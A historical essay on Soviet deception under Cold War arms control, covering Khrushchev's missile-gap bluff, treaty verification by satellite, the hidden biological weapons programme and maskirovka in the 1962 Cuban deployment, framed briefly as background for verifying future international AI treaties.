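# Soviet deception and concealment under Cold War arms control, and what it implies for reassurance about AI

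## The treaties, the means of checking them, and the Soviet institutions involved

Between 1957 and the early 1990s the Soviet Union repeatedly misled other governments about its weapons, sometimes while negotiating limits on them and sometimes after accepting those limits. Nikita Khrushchev, who led the country until 1964, exaggerated its missile force in the late 1950s and secretly sent missiles to Cuba in 1962. Under his successors the Soviet Union built a large radar where a treaty did not allow one, ran a biological weapons programme while belonging to the treaty that banned them, and developed new nerve agents while its diplomats discussed a ban on chemical arms. Outsiders discovered the missiles in Cuba within weeks, but the biological programme stayed largely hidden for most of two decades.

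Governments that agreed to limit advanced AI would have to convince one another that they were keeping their word. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) expects the difficulties to resemble those of nuclear arms control: well-resourced adversaries, secrets that each side wants to protect, and dual-use equipment, which has both permitted and prohibited uses.

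### What the treaties prohibited

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system shoots down incoming missiles. Moscow at first saw no reason to limit such systems, since it regarded defence as moral and offence as immoral. The eventual compromise was to negotiate about defences and offensive missiles together (Nazarkin, 2021). The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972; text reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory. Each could defend two small areas (cut to one by a 1974 protocol), with at most 100 interceptor missiles per area. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outward, because a large radar deep inside could also help direct a nationwide defence. Each side checked the other with its own satellites and other sensors, and took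 its doubts to a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements on offensive weapons. An interim agreement in 1972 broadly froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. A 1979 treaty set equal ceilings on missile launchers and heavy bombers, but the United States never ratified it. Neither agreement provided for inspectors.

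The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975. It forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons, but allows work on vaccines and other protective or peaceful uses. It had no verification provisions (Leitenberg 1996, *Biological Weapons Arms Control*). A member that suspected another of a violation could consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto. In 1986 the members agreed to exchange information about certain laboratories each year as a confidence-building measure, but nobody inspected what a state chose to declare.

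The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) took two decades longer. It opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in 1997. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires members to destroy their existing stocks. Members declare their stocks and plants, an international organisation inspects them, and any member can demand an inspection of a suspect site in another member state.

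### Checking from outside

"National technical means" is the treaty term for a state's own satellites, radars and listening posts that it uses to check another state from outside that state's territory. The ABM Treaty gave them legal standing. Each party would use them to check compliance, and neither would interfere with the other's or use "deliberate concealment measures" that hindered them. The SALT agreements repeated these provisions.

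The rule on concealment did not require either side to change its existing construction practices, so a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could go on doing so. It also did not require either side to tell the truth about what a satellite had photographed. A government could put up a building in full view and lie about its purpose without breaking the rule.

National technical means worked best for objects that are large, few and hard to move. This is largely why SALT counted launchers, which satellites can see, rather than missiles or warheads in storage. A satellite photograph of a vaccine plant doesn't show what is in the fermenters inside, so national technical means could identify a suspected biological weapons site but could hardly establish whether the suspicion was correct.

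Soviet negotiators added little information of their own. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington from 1962 to 1986, told a 1994 meeting of former officials that his side never volunteered a figure for its nuclear arms, but waited for the American number and then accepted or adjusted it (transcript prepared by Savranskaya and Welch, 1994, *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust*). He overstated this a little, since the two governments did exchange agreed totals with the 1979 treaty, but his account shows how far verification in the 1970s relied on what the United States could find out for itself.

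### Why Moscow kept inspectors out until 1986

On-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors visit a facility, was the obvious remedy, but Moscow refused it for decades. Its official argument was that inspectors who arrived before the weapons were gone would be spies. In July 1961 Khrushchev told John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, that verification should correspond to each stage of disarmament, according to the Wilson Center's *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961).

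The argument had some merit, since a country loses something by letting its opponent in if its main military advantage over an open society is that the opponent cannot find its bases. But secrecy also hid weakness, even as late as February 1987. That month the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov proposed inviting Americans to the Sary Shagan test range, where the Pentagon claimed to see laser weapons. Party staff objected that the visitors would quickly notice how old the equipment was. The leadership turned the idea down, passing up a chance to disprove a false accusation because the truth was embarrassing. The papers appear in Hoffman (2010), *The Glasnost tours*.

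Habit and institutional interest also mattered. Dobrynin once asked whether the diplomats negotiating about bombers could visit an airfield to see one, and learned that they could not. A military that would not show its aircraft to its own country's negotiators was unlikely to show them to NATO. In the biological field, the Soviet Union also had a violation to hide.

The change came at the Stockholm conference on military confidence-building in Europe, which 35 states attended from January 1984 to September 1986. For the first eighteen months, the Soviet side wanted declarations of good intent, while the NATO countries wanted concrete measures. In late summer 1986, the Soviet Union accepted inspection. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* described this as the first time it had allowed a foreign power automatic inspection of conventional forces deep in its territory. Hotta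 (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, credits the decision to Mikhail Gorbachev, the new General Secretary; Eduard Shevardnadze, a Foreign Minister with no diplomatic experience; and the Soviet negotiator at Stockholm, who together overrode the KGB and the military. Hotta doubts the common view that the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 was decisive.

The Stockholm agreement covered troop manoeuvres, and no state had to accept more than three inspections a year. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 abolished a whole class of missiles. Its verification measures went much further, with detailed exchanges of data and inspectors at missile bases. Neither agreement covered biological laboratories.

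### Who decided, and who knew

Six bodies recur in the cases. The last column gives the usual position, with exceptions in every row.

| Body | Its part in weapons and arms control | What it usually knew of secret weapons work |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo | The party's highest decision-making body, under the General Secretary | The existence of major programmes; few members followed the detail |
| Central Committee staff | Party officials who drafted decisions and supervised the defence industries | A good deal about missiles; very little about biological weapons, outside a small circle |
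| General Staff | Planned for war and decided which weapons the forces needed | More than any other body about military plans, though in separate compartments |
| Military-Industrial Commission (VPK) | Coordinated the ministries that designed and built weapons | The programmes it managed, including, in time, the biological one |
| KGB | Handled state security and foreign intelligence | A great deal, since it guarded the secrets |
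| Foreign Ministry | Conducted the negotiations | Little, apart from a few senior officials |

The evidence for the bottom row is unusually direct. Dobrynin said at the 1994 meeting, in pages published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, that the Foreign Ministry "really knew very little" of military matters, whereas the KGB "knew everything". He said diplomats did not know the Soviet names of the weapons they discussed and used NATO's instead. He called the bomber at issue in SALT the Backfire in his own telegrams to Moscow, and the only photograph of it he ever saw was in an American magazine. Dobrynin had some interest in presenting the diplomats as innocent, and his remark about the KGB was half a joke. But he said this in front of Soviet generals and cited two of them in support.

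Compartmentalisation, the practice of restricting each secret to the few people who needed it, was strictest for biological weapons. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that the programme was classified more highly than nuclear weapons, because international law was about to forbid it, and that access required a special "F" clearance. He thinks it highly likely that few people even in the General Staff knew of the plans to expand it around 1970. Top leaders did not necessarily want to know more. One senior Soviet general told interviewers that Leonid Brezhnev, General Secretary from 1964 to 1982, disliked thinking about military questions and left them to the Minister of Defence.

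In 1969 the Politburo set up a commission to bring the institutions together and supervise the arms talks. Insiders called it the Big Five, and Savel'yev and Detinov (1995), in *The Big Five*, describe it from their own experience. A working group, the Little Five, prepared the commission's business. The group drew on the Defence Ministry, the Foreign Ministry, the KGB, the VPK and the Central Committee staff, and some 30 to 40 people came to its meetings. CNA (2024), a US research organisation, treats the arrangement as a model of a fully engaged process, but warns that the military's influence in such a process depends on how far it can monopolise the relevant information. On Dobrynin's account, the Soviet military largely monopolised it. Even Georgy Kornienko, a senior diplomat who sat in the Five, seemed to him on shaky ground.

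Gorbachev appointed his own people to these institutions. The CIA's *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987) noted his promotion of Lev Zaikov, a close ally, to party secretary in charge of the defence industry, alongside Shevardnadze's appointment. By 1990 some diplomats certainly knew about the biological programme, or had guessed. In the University of Maryland's (2013) account, when an official of the programme brought Deputy Foreign Minister Viktor Karpov a draft reply to a Western protest, Karpov told him that none of it was true. For most of the period, though, a Soviet diplomat could sincerely deny a programme that existed, so a Western listener could infer very little from his sincerity.

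### Four acts that are easy to confuse

"Soviet cheating" covers four things that differ in law and in motive.

Overstating strength means claiming weapons one does not have, to impress or deter. It breaks no arms control treaty. Khrushchev's missile claims are the famous example, but the practice continued after him. Zilinskas argues that Soviet deception in the 1970s led senior American officials to fear a Soviet lead in chemical weapons, though Soviet planners themselves seem to have given these weapons a minor role. The Soviet Union could therefore exaggerate one arsenal while hiding another.

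No treaty in 1962 forbade the Soviet Union to station missiles in Cuba with the Cuban government's consent, so the secrecy was a matter of timing and surprise. In Time's *Khrushchev's Secret Tapes*, Khrushchev recalls that he meant to announce the missiles loudly once they were in place.

Hiding a treaty violation is different because the state has promised not to do what it is hiding. It cannot plan to reveal the secret later, and every official denial adds to what it would have to admit.

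A state breaks no promise by developing a weapon before a ban takes effect, at least until it signs the ban. The BWC required its members to keep negotiating about chemical weapons but let them continue developing new ones in the meantime. Such work still gives the other negotiators good reason to wonder what the state will do with the results after it signs.

In order of date, the cases are these:

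- 1957–1961: Khrushchev claims a missile force far larger than the real one (overstating strength).
- 1962: the Soviet Union ships nuclear missiles to Cuba in secret (hiding a lawful deployment).
- Early 1970s to at least 1992: an ostensibly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, works on biological weapons (hiding a treaty violation).
- 1979: anthrax kills dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, and officials blame tainted meat (a cover story, or prepared innocent explanation, for the same violation).
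- 1970s to early 1990s: Soviet chemists develop the nerve agents known as Novichok (developing a weapon before a ban takes effect).
- 1983–1989: American satellites find a radar near Krasnoyarsk, far from the border, and Moscow denies for six years that it breaks the ABM Treaty (a treaty violation in the open, under a false account of its purpose).

### The sources, and what remains closed

Defectors supplied most of what outsiders know about the biological programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, reached Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, the author of *Biohazard* and first deputy chief of Biopreparat from 1988 to 1992, left for the United States later. They knew the laboratories at first hand but knew about high-level politics mostly by hearsay, because even Biopreparat's managers lacked clearance for it. Accounts also differ on details such as the date of Pasechnik's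 defection, which Zilinskas puts in March 1989 and Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, puts in late October. The later date fits better with Soviet memoranda that show officials preparing for awkward questions that December.

Many declassified Western files cover the earlier cases. CIA (1960) collected Khrushchev's statements on war since 1957, and CIA (1964) reconstructed the Cuban deployment in detail. Such files are most useful for showing what Western analysts believed at the time, and those analysts sometimes knew little. In a 1963 estimate quoted by Leitenberg, American analysts assumed an active Soviet biological research effort but could identify no plant for mass production. Two decades later, Jones (1984) wrote that "we really don't know" what part the Soviet Defence Council, the leadership's inner committee on military affairs, played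 in decisions.

The papers of Vitaly Katayev (or Kataev) are the nearest thing to an inside view. He was a missile designer who joined the Central Committee staff in 1974 and worked there on arms control until 1990. Porfirenko's *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* (2007) lists twenty boxes at the Hoover Institution in California, including his working diaries, directives to negotiators, and files on the Krasnoyarsk radar and on biological weapons. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The Kataev Archive* (2009), Katayev deposited half of the material himself, and the journalist David Hoffman arranged for the rest to leave Russia. The papers are one official's copies, some of them drafts, and not a systematic record. Their coverage of biological weapons is strongest for 1989 and 1990, when Moscow was deciding what to tell the West, and they contain far less about how the programme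 began.

Zilinskas wrote in 2016 that the Russian state still classified its documents on the Soviet offensive biological weapons programme, and that none of the officers who ran it had spoken about it except to deny that it existed or was offensive. The military's biological institutes were still closed to outsiders. The memorandum that supposedly persuaded the party leadership around 1970 to apply genetic engineering to weapons is known only through Pasechnik, who never read it and learned its contents from friends in the Academy of Sciences.

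## Khrushchev's missile claims and the missile gap, 1957 to 1961

Khrushchev's missile claims reached American analysts who had just overestimated Soviet bombers. At the Aviation Day display over Moscow in July 1955, American air attachés counted 28 of the new Bison long-range bombers, in waves of ten, nine and nine. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the same ten aircraft had apparently circled back and flown past again. Air Force analysts assumed the Soviet Union had about twice as many as they had seen, and the official estimate in 1956 was that it would have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. The Soviet Union eventually built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 of another bomber, the Bear, in service.

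*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, reprints the journalist Fred Kaplan's account of how this "bomber gap" closed. CIA economists who had studied Soviet factory markings looked at the tail numbers of new Bisons and found numbers ending in 10 to 14 and in 20 to 24, but none ending in 15 to 19. The factory was making bombers in batches of five, not the ten the Air Force had assumed. The analysts had much less evidence about Soviet missiles, because no American had ever seen one.

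### From a test flight to "mass production"

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet government announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), the R-7, which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. On 4 October a rocket of the same type put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. Both achievements were real, and no other country had managed either.

The R-7 was a poor weapon, though. It was about twice as bulky as the American Atlas missile and could travel long distances only by rail. Its propellants did not keep, so each missile needed storage at the launch site for at least five large rail tank cars of fuel and oxidiser. American analysts later concluded that some time in 1958 the Soviet leaders had decided to field only a few R-7s and wait for smaller successors.

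Khrushchev publicly exaggerated Soviet missile production. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* recounts that after Sputnik he bragged that Soviet factories "were turning out missiles like sausages". Early in 1959 he announced that the country had organised mass production of ICBMs. That November he said that a single factory had produced 250 long-range rockets in a year, and in January 1960 he told the Soviet parliament that rockets would replace almost all military aircraft. When his son Sergei asked him why he exaggerated, he answered that the number of missiles mattered less than American belief in Soviet power.

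Western intelligence could confirm parts of this. Radars in Turkey tracked the test flights, and a U-2, a high-flying American spy plane, had photographed the launch site at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan three weeks before the August announcement. Khrushchev lied mainly about the number of missiles, which outsiders could not check.

Soviet security made Khrushchev's missile claims very hard to check. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) describes crews who moved missile equipment at night, officials who harassed or rerouted Western travellers, and a system of false addresses that hid where missile troops were stationed. Moscow would not print the name Tyuratam even after Western newspapers had. Khrushchev publicly apologised for withholding the names of prize-winning rocket scientists, saying that Western provocateurs might target them. In January 1960 he made the secrecy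 part of the threat when he said that so large a country could disperse its rockets and camouflage them well.

### How an announcement became a number

American analysts did not accept everything Khrushchev said, but they relied on him for the date when missile production began. Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, whose once-classified CIA history Bird and Bird also reprint, found that an internal paper from June 1959 treated his statement that mass production had begun as fact. By August 1960 the agencies had agreed that production "probably began in early 1959", but acknowledged that they had no direct evidence of its rate.

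In June 1961 the CIA and its partner agencies estimated Soviet missile production using an assumed rate. They reasoned that one large factory, which they had not identified, could reach 10 to 15 missiles a month after about 18 months, and so could have built 200 to 300 by the middle of that year.

In a second calculation, analysts worked out how many missiles the Soviet Union would need to cripple the American bomber bases, and asked whether its leaders would think the effort worthwhile. The estimate of February 1960, printed in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, put that requirement at 400 to 500 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. Its drafters saw no sign of a crash programme on that scale, and settled on a forecast of 140 to 200. A year later Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, wrote that the evidence on production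 and deployment was so fragmentary that he would have preferred to give no numbers, but he felt that the weapon's importance left him no choice.

### The estimates beside the real force

The table compares the main National Intelligence Estimates, the agreed judgments of the American intelligence agencies, with the number of launchers the Soviet Union actually had. Launchers are a better measure than missiles because a missile cannot be fired without one. The 1957 entry counts missiles because the agencies did not project launchers until 1960. The August 1960 figures come from the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. The June and September 1961 figures and the actual numbers come from Parkinson and Potter.

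| Estimate made | Date it refers to | Main estimate | Air Force figure | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 | 500 missiles | 500 missiles by 1960 | 4 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1963 | 400 (CIA director's choice) | 700 | 91 |
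| June 1961 | Mid-1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | 4 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1962 | 100–200 | 300 | 38 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1963 | 150–300 | 550 | 91 |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 | Dissented, expecting faster growth | 4 (mid-1961) |

Counts of the actual Soviet force differ slightly. The Arms Control Association counts two ICBMs deployed by the end of 1960, while Parkinson and Potter count four launchers from the middle of that year. The United States had its first operational ICBM in September 1959, before the Soviet Union, and never fell behind.

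Two figures in later histories do not match the original estimates. The Arms Control Association says the CIA predicted early in 1960 that the Soviets would have 36 missiles by the end of the year and 100 by mid-1961. The estimate that the agencies approved that February predicted 35 on launchers by mid-1960 and at least 140 a year later. Kaplan writes that the Army and Navy dissented in the same document, predicting only 50 missiles by mid-1961. In February they expected about 140 on launchers by that date. They lowered their forecast to about 50 in August 1960, and by June 1961 they said "a few", which was correct.

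In the estimate of February 1960, the Air Force and the other agencies predicted similar Soviet missile forces for 1960 and 1961, and all of their predictions were far too high. The Air Force disagreed with the others about later years because it thought Moscow wanted decisive superiority and would keep building missiles until it achieved it.

### Why British analysts did better on one kind of missile

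The British Joint Intelligence Committee had much the same raw material, very probably including the American radar data, but was calmer about ICBMs. British archival records cited in *Living in the Shadow* (O'Daly, 2016) show that it judged that Khrushchev "frequently exaggerates" progress with missiles. It also expected a longer delay between testing a missile and deploying it, and believed that the space programme was taking resources from the military one. The committee had its own lapses, such as allowing in 1959 that "hundreds" of ICBMs might be available by 1962, but it never thought it likely that the Soviet Union already had a large force.

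The committee did worse on missiles that could reach Britain. In October 1959 it thought the Soviet Union might have 700 to 800 missiles with a range of about 650 nautical miles. A few months later, American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would have 250 missiles of that class by mid-1960. British fears of a surprise missile attack contributed to the 1960 cancellation of Blue Streak, a British missile intended for underground silos. O'Daly judges that the intelligence behind that decision was inaccurate.

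The difference probably comes from assumptions that happened to suit one case and not the other. By 1959 Soviet crews had fired few ICBMs but some 350 shorter-range missiles, so an analyst who inferred deployment from testing would be cautious about ICBMs and alarmed about shorter-range missiles. British analysts also assumed that the Soviets would aim to destroy Britain early in any war, much as the Americans assumed that Moscow was building whatever it needed to destroy American bombers.

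British services had interests too, but theirs gave them reason to play down Soviet missiles. In a 1960 review of military intelligence, Field Marshal Sir Gerald Templer suggested that no air force could judge dispassionately a weapon that threatened its reason for existing. The Royal Air Force, whose future depended on bombers, angrily rejected the suggestion. The US Air Force, by contrast, was going to operate the American ICBMs, so a large Soviet missile force would strengthen its claims.

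### How aircraft, satellites and a spy closed the gap

The analysts had to show that launch sites did not exist, which was harder than confirming one that did, because a photograph of empty forest could not rule out missiles elsewhere. The missile was so large that its launch sites had to be near a railway, which narrowed the search. But the U-2 made only 24 successful flights over the Soviet Union, and President Eisenhower suspended them for sixteen months at the height of the controversy. In April 1960 a working group assessed about 95 suspected locations. It confirmed one, the Tyuratam test range, and listed four others as possible.

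The CIA's analysts noticed how little evidence of ICBMs they were finding. Roland Inlow, who ran the agency's missile branch, calculated that deploying 500 ICBMs would take up to 500,000 construction workers, but analysts had seen no sign of such a workforce. In August 1960 the Army's intelligence chief formally complained that his colleagues were setting such negative evidence aside. The usual reply was that large areas of the Soviet Union had not been photographed. On 1 May that year, Soviet air defences had shot down the U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers, whose targets included Plesetsk in northern Russia, the R-7's only operational base.

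The first successful Corona reconnaissance satellite flew that August and returned more usable film of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights combined. A second mission in December photographed Plesetsk. The pictures were coarse, but they covered vast areas, and over the following months one suspected missile site after another turned out to be either something else or still in the early stages of construction.

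Another clue came from an accident in October 1960, when a new type of missile exploded at Tyuratam and killed Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the Soviet rocket forces, and many others. Moscow Radio announced that he had died in an air crash. CIA analysts noticed unusual flights into Tyuratam and a three-month halt in testing, and gradually worked out what had happened. The Soviets were developing a second-generation missile, which made it more plausible that Moscow had never meant to deploy many R-7s.

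Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who spied for Britain and the United States, first met his Western handlers in person in April 1961. He told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that the ICBM force barely existed, but that there would eventually be many missiles because the whole economy was working towards them. Inlow reacted to Penkovsky's report by noticing how little evidence there had been for a large force. The estimate issued that June still put the force at 50 to 100. New Corona photographs in June and July led the agencies to cut the figure to between 10 and 25 on 21 September.

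The public learned in stages that there was no missile gap. In February 1961 Robert McNamara, the new Secretary of Defense, told reporters that he saw no gap, but the White House quickly disowned the remark. On 25 September the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to promote the idea of a gap, reported the new estimate in the *Washington Post*. The official disclosure came on 21 October, when Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, spoke to a business audience in Virginia. He said that the American nuclear forces left after a Soviet surprise attack would be at least as powerful as everything the Soviet Union could launch in that attack. He added that the Iron Curtain did not oblige Americans to take the Kremlin's boasts at face value. He did not mention the satellites, which remained secret.

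### How much of the error was Khrushchev's doing

The dates suggest that Khrushchev's boasts were not the main cause of American fears of a missile gap. American forecasts peaked in December 1957, more than a year before he announced mass production, and fell gradually through 1959 and 1960, when he was boasting most. The R-7 and Sputnik were what alarmed the specialists. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), a post-mortem drafted in 1968 by the estimator Howard Stoertz, lists Khrushchev's statements as only one influence among several. Stoertz put more weight on the lack of evidence, which he attributed to Soviet security and America's short experience with missiles. He was partly defending his own office, but the declining forecasts support his account.

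Soviet secrecy left American analysts to rely on assumptions. The figure of 500 was first a forecast of Soviet bombers. According to Kaplan, when the bombers did not appear, Air Force analysts applied the same number to missiles, because they still believed that Moscow was preparing to destroy American forces and needed about that many weapons to do it. Nearly everyone also expected the Soviet Union to build up steadily whatever missile it was testing. Few people considered that the leadership might show off a rocket and then not buy many of them.

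The military services' budget interests explain the differences between the estimates better than they explain the error the estimates shared. The Air Force gave the highest figures, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. But the State Department had no missiles to buy, and in 1960 its analysts' estimate fell between those of the CIA and the Air Force. The CIA's figure for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. The Army and Navy came closest to the truth even though they had a motive to give low estimates, so an agency's motive was a poor guide to whether it was right.

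Lobbying once helped to correct the estimate by accident. In August 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas missile, went with Senator Stuart Symington to tell the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, that his staff were missing Soviet tests. Dulles replied that there had been only six. Lanphier pointed out that a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it, so six were too few for the Soviets to have 100 operational missiles within a year or two, as forecast. He meant this as proof that the CIA had miscounted the tests. Dulles's staff spent the next months checking and found that the forecast was wrong because they had counted the tests correctly.

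Electoral politics spread the error more than it created it. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. Day uses Dulles's own letter in *Of myths and missiles* to show that Dulles had briefed Kennedy on the intelligence that July. But official estimates still projected hundreds of Soviet missiles, so Kennedy could cite them and did not have to invent anything. Eisenhower doubted the gap because he had seen the bomber gap vanish. He could not explain his confidence in public without revealing the U-2, so American secrecy also protected Khrushchev's bluff.

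The specialists would probably have made most of the same mistake even if Khrushchev had kept silent. His claims gave them a starting date for production and gave newspapers and politicians something to quote. Soviet secrecy contributed more to the mistake than his claims did, because it kept anyone from disproving even baseless guesses.

### Secrecy as protection for weakness

A state that exaggerates its strength has to stop others from counting its weapons. In July 1955, the month of the Bison flypast, Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. Khrushchev dismissed the idea as espionage. In July 1961 he told McCloy that inspection should keep pace with disarmament. He had perhaps four ICBM launchers at the time, and a few inspectors travelling along the railways could have found this out.

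Khrushchev also had a sound military reason to refuse inspections. British analysts noted that the missiles stood in the open and took a long time to fuel. An enemy who knew where all four launchers were could have destroyed them with a few bombers, so secrecy protected the missiles as well as his claims about them. He would have had this reason to keep inspectors away even if he had never boasted.

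Refusing inspection is therefore weak evidence of hidden strength. The intelligence staff of Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force, took Soviet refusal as a sign of strength and told officials that ICBMs were hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries. A government may refuse inspection because it is breaking a promise, but an honest government may also refuse because it is weak, and outsiders may be unable to tell the difference. Soviet embarrassment about backwardness also helped keep Americans out of the Sary Shagan test range in 1987.

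Satellites let Washington count launchers from orbit without Soviet consent, so keeping inspectors away no longer hid the size of the missile force. In 1972, Moscow formally accepted that each side would check the other by satellite. By then it had a large missile force, which must have made the concession easier.

### What the bluff gained and what it cost

Khrushchev wanted the Western powers out of West Berlin, or at least a treaty that recognised East Germany. In November 1958 he gave them six months to agree. NATO held together, and the deadline passed without an agreement. He renewed the demand in June 1961. In August East Germany built the Wall, which stopped the flight of its citizens but left the Western garrisons in place. Khrushchev withdrew his latest deadline on 17 October, four days before Gilpatric spoke.

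Fear of Soviet missiles may have made Western governments more willing to talk, and it won Khrushchev attention and prestige, but he got neither the treaty nor the withdrawal. Some of the fear came from actual Soviet forces rather than the bluff. In February 1960 American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had 160 launchers for missiles that could reach Western Europe but not the United States, and it did have many medium-range missiles of this kind. These missiles and the Soviet army around Berlin gave Khrushchev real leverage over America's allies.

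The bluff saved money at first because it let Khrushchev skip a costly first generation of ICBMs. The estimators of February 1960 had argued that Moscow would avoid a crash programme partly because it would provoke American countermeasures. But Khrushchev provoked the countermeasures without having the missiles. After the Soviet successes of 1957, Washington started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Kennedy sped up the Polaris submarine and Minuteman missile programmes in his first months in office, and by 1967 the United States had 41 of the submarines and 1,000 of the missiles.

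Nobody can say how many American missiles were due to Khrushchev's claims. The Air Force wanted far more than 1,000, and Kennedy's build-up continued after he knew that the gap was false. Another argument for the build-up was that American bombers on open airfields were vulnerable even to a modest attack. Still, the false forecasts set the scale of planning. At the RAND Corporation, an Air Force think tank, analysts who wanted a cautiously low figure for the Soviet force tested their conclusions against 150 or 250 missiles, unaware that some intelligence agencies predicted 50.

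By mid-1962 the Soviet Union had 38 ICBM launchers, and the United States had more and knew it. The Soviet Union sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba that summer partly to improve this position quickly.

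## Maskirovka and the secret deployment of missiles to Cuba

Khrushchev, who in the late 1950s had claimed missiles he did not have, sent real ones to Cuba in the summer of 1962 and denied it. The Soviet armed forces had a doctrine for such deception, called maskirovka, which combined concealment, camouflage, decoys and disinformation to mislead an opponent. The Center for Strategic Technology's *Maskirovka* (1982) translates the term as camouflage, concealment and deception.

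### The doctrine and its three levels

The Red Army was teaching maskirovka within a few years of the revolution. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reproduces a February 1923 journal from the army's Higher Schools of Military Maskirovka. According to the Kyiv Post, the high command in 1924 wanted deception to be active, natural, varied and continuous. It listed four methods. Secrecy hides what is there. Imitation creates fakes, such as dummy airfields. Demonstrative actions are real troop movements meant to draw attention away from the main effort. Disinformation feeds the enemy false reports.

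Soviet field regulations of 1943 made maskirovka every commander's responsibility. At the tactical level, from battalion to division, it meant mostly concealment. At the operational level, armies and groups of armies tried to hide where and when they would attack. At the strategic level, the Supreme High Command and the General Staff misled the enemy about whole campaigns. A later Soviet definition extended strategic maskirovka to the country's political and military capabilities. Hansen (2002), in *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis*, cites a 1979 US Defense Intelligence Agency study whose analysts thought the Soviet army had probably deceived its enemies on the battlefield more often and more successfully than any other army.

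Western analysts disagreed about how much of the deception they saw in peacetime was centrally planned. Hansen writes that the General Staff set up a special maskirovka directorate in the 1980s, but his only source is a defector from Soviet military intelligence who wrote as "Viktor Suvorov". Others argued that outsiders mistook ordinary Soviet secrecy or confusion for a deliberate plan. *Soviet Strategic Deception 1955-1981* points out that a country that indicates one thing and does another may simply be confused, and the plans that would settle the question rarely become public.

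Cuba is a rare case in which many of the plans became public, and they contain evidence for each side. The General Staff planned the deception centrally, down to the soldiers' boots. But only a handful of operations officers did this work, and Hansen himself assumes that no maskirovka directorate existed in 1962. Much of the rest was habit. For example, the Soviet Union normally closed a port to foreigners while ships were loading munitions, so a closed port did not indicate a special operation.

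### A plan in a colonel's handwriting

Khrushchev decided to put missiles in Cuba during a visit to Bulgaria in mid-May 1962, and the party leadership approved the idea in principle on 24 May. *Mind-Sets and Missiles* (Absher, 2009) gives these dates. Absher worked on the CIA's Cuban estimates as a junior analyst that summer. Two senior colleagues warned Khrushchev against the plan. Anastas Mikoyan, the First Deputy Prime Minister, doubted that the operation could stay secret or that the Americans would accept the missiles. Andrei Gromyko, the Foreign Minister, predicted a political explosion in the United States.

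The General Staff at first assigned four generals and a colonel to the planning. According to Hansen, who relies heavily on General Anatoly Gribkov's memoir, they used no typists. The colonel had good handwriting, so he wrote out the proposal, and the full plan was still handwritten when Khrushchev approved it on 7 July. Officers carried every document by hand, and nobody was to send even a coded message about the deployment. Hansen says this rule held through October. That can't be quite right, since Moscow cabled orders to its commander in Cuba on 22 October, but for months the rule gave American codebreakers nothing to intercept from the people in charge.

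The planners knew little about Cuba or about missiles. On 29 May Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, arrived in Havana as "Engineer Petrov", a member of an agricultural delegation. He and his experts believed the army could install the missiles without the Americans noticing. Sharaf Rashidov, the politician who led the delegation, thought the missiles would blend in with the palm trees. Mikoyan considered Biryuzov a fool. According to Yesin (2013), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, none of the General Staff officers who knew of the plan was a missile specialist. Yesin served in Cuba as a young missile officer and later became chief of staff of the missile forces.

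### Winter boots and sealed envelopes

The planners named the operation Anadyr, after a river and a bomber base in the far north-east of Siberia. Many units packed skis, felt boots and fleece-lined parkas. Missile engineers needed a more precise cover story, so they were told that they were taking intercontinental missiles to Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic island where the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons. After reaching Cuba, one general asked Gribkov why he had winter clothing. Gribkov told him to think like an adult and explained that a single set of tropical kit could have revealed the destination. Yesin's unit, in the Baltic region, received orders in June to pack for an exercise. He learned where he was going more than a month later, on a freighter in the Atlantic.

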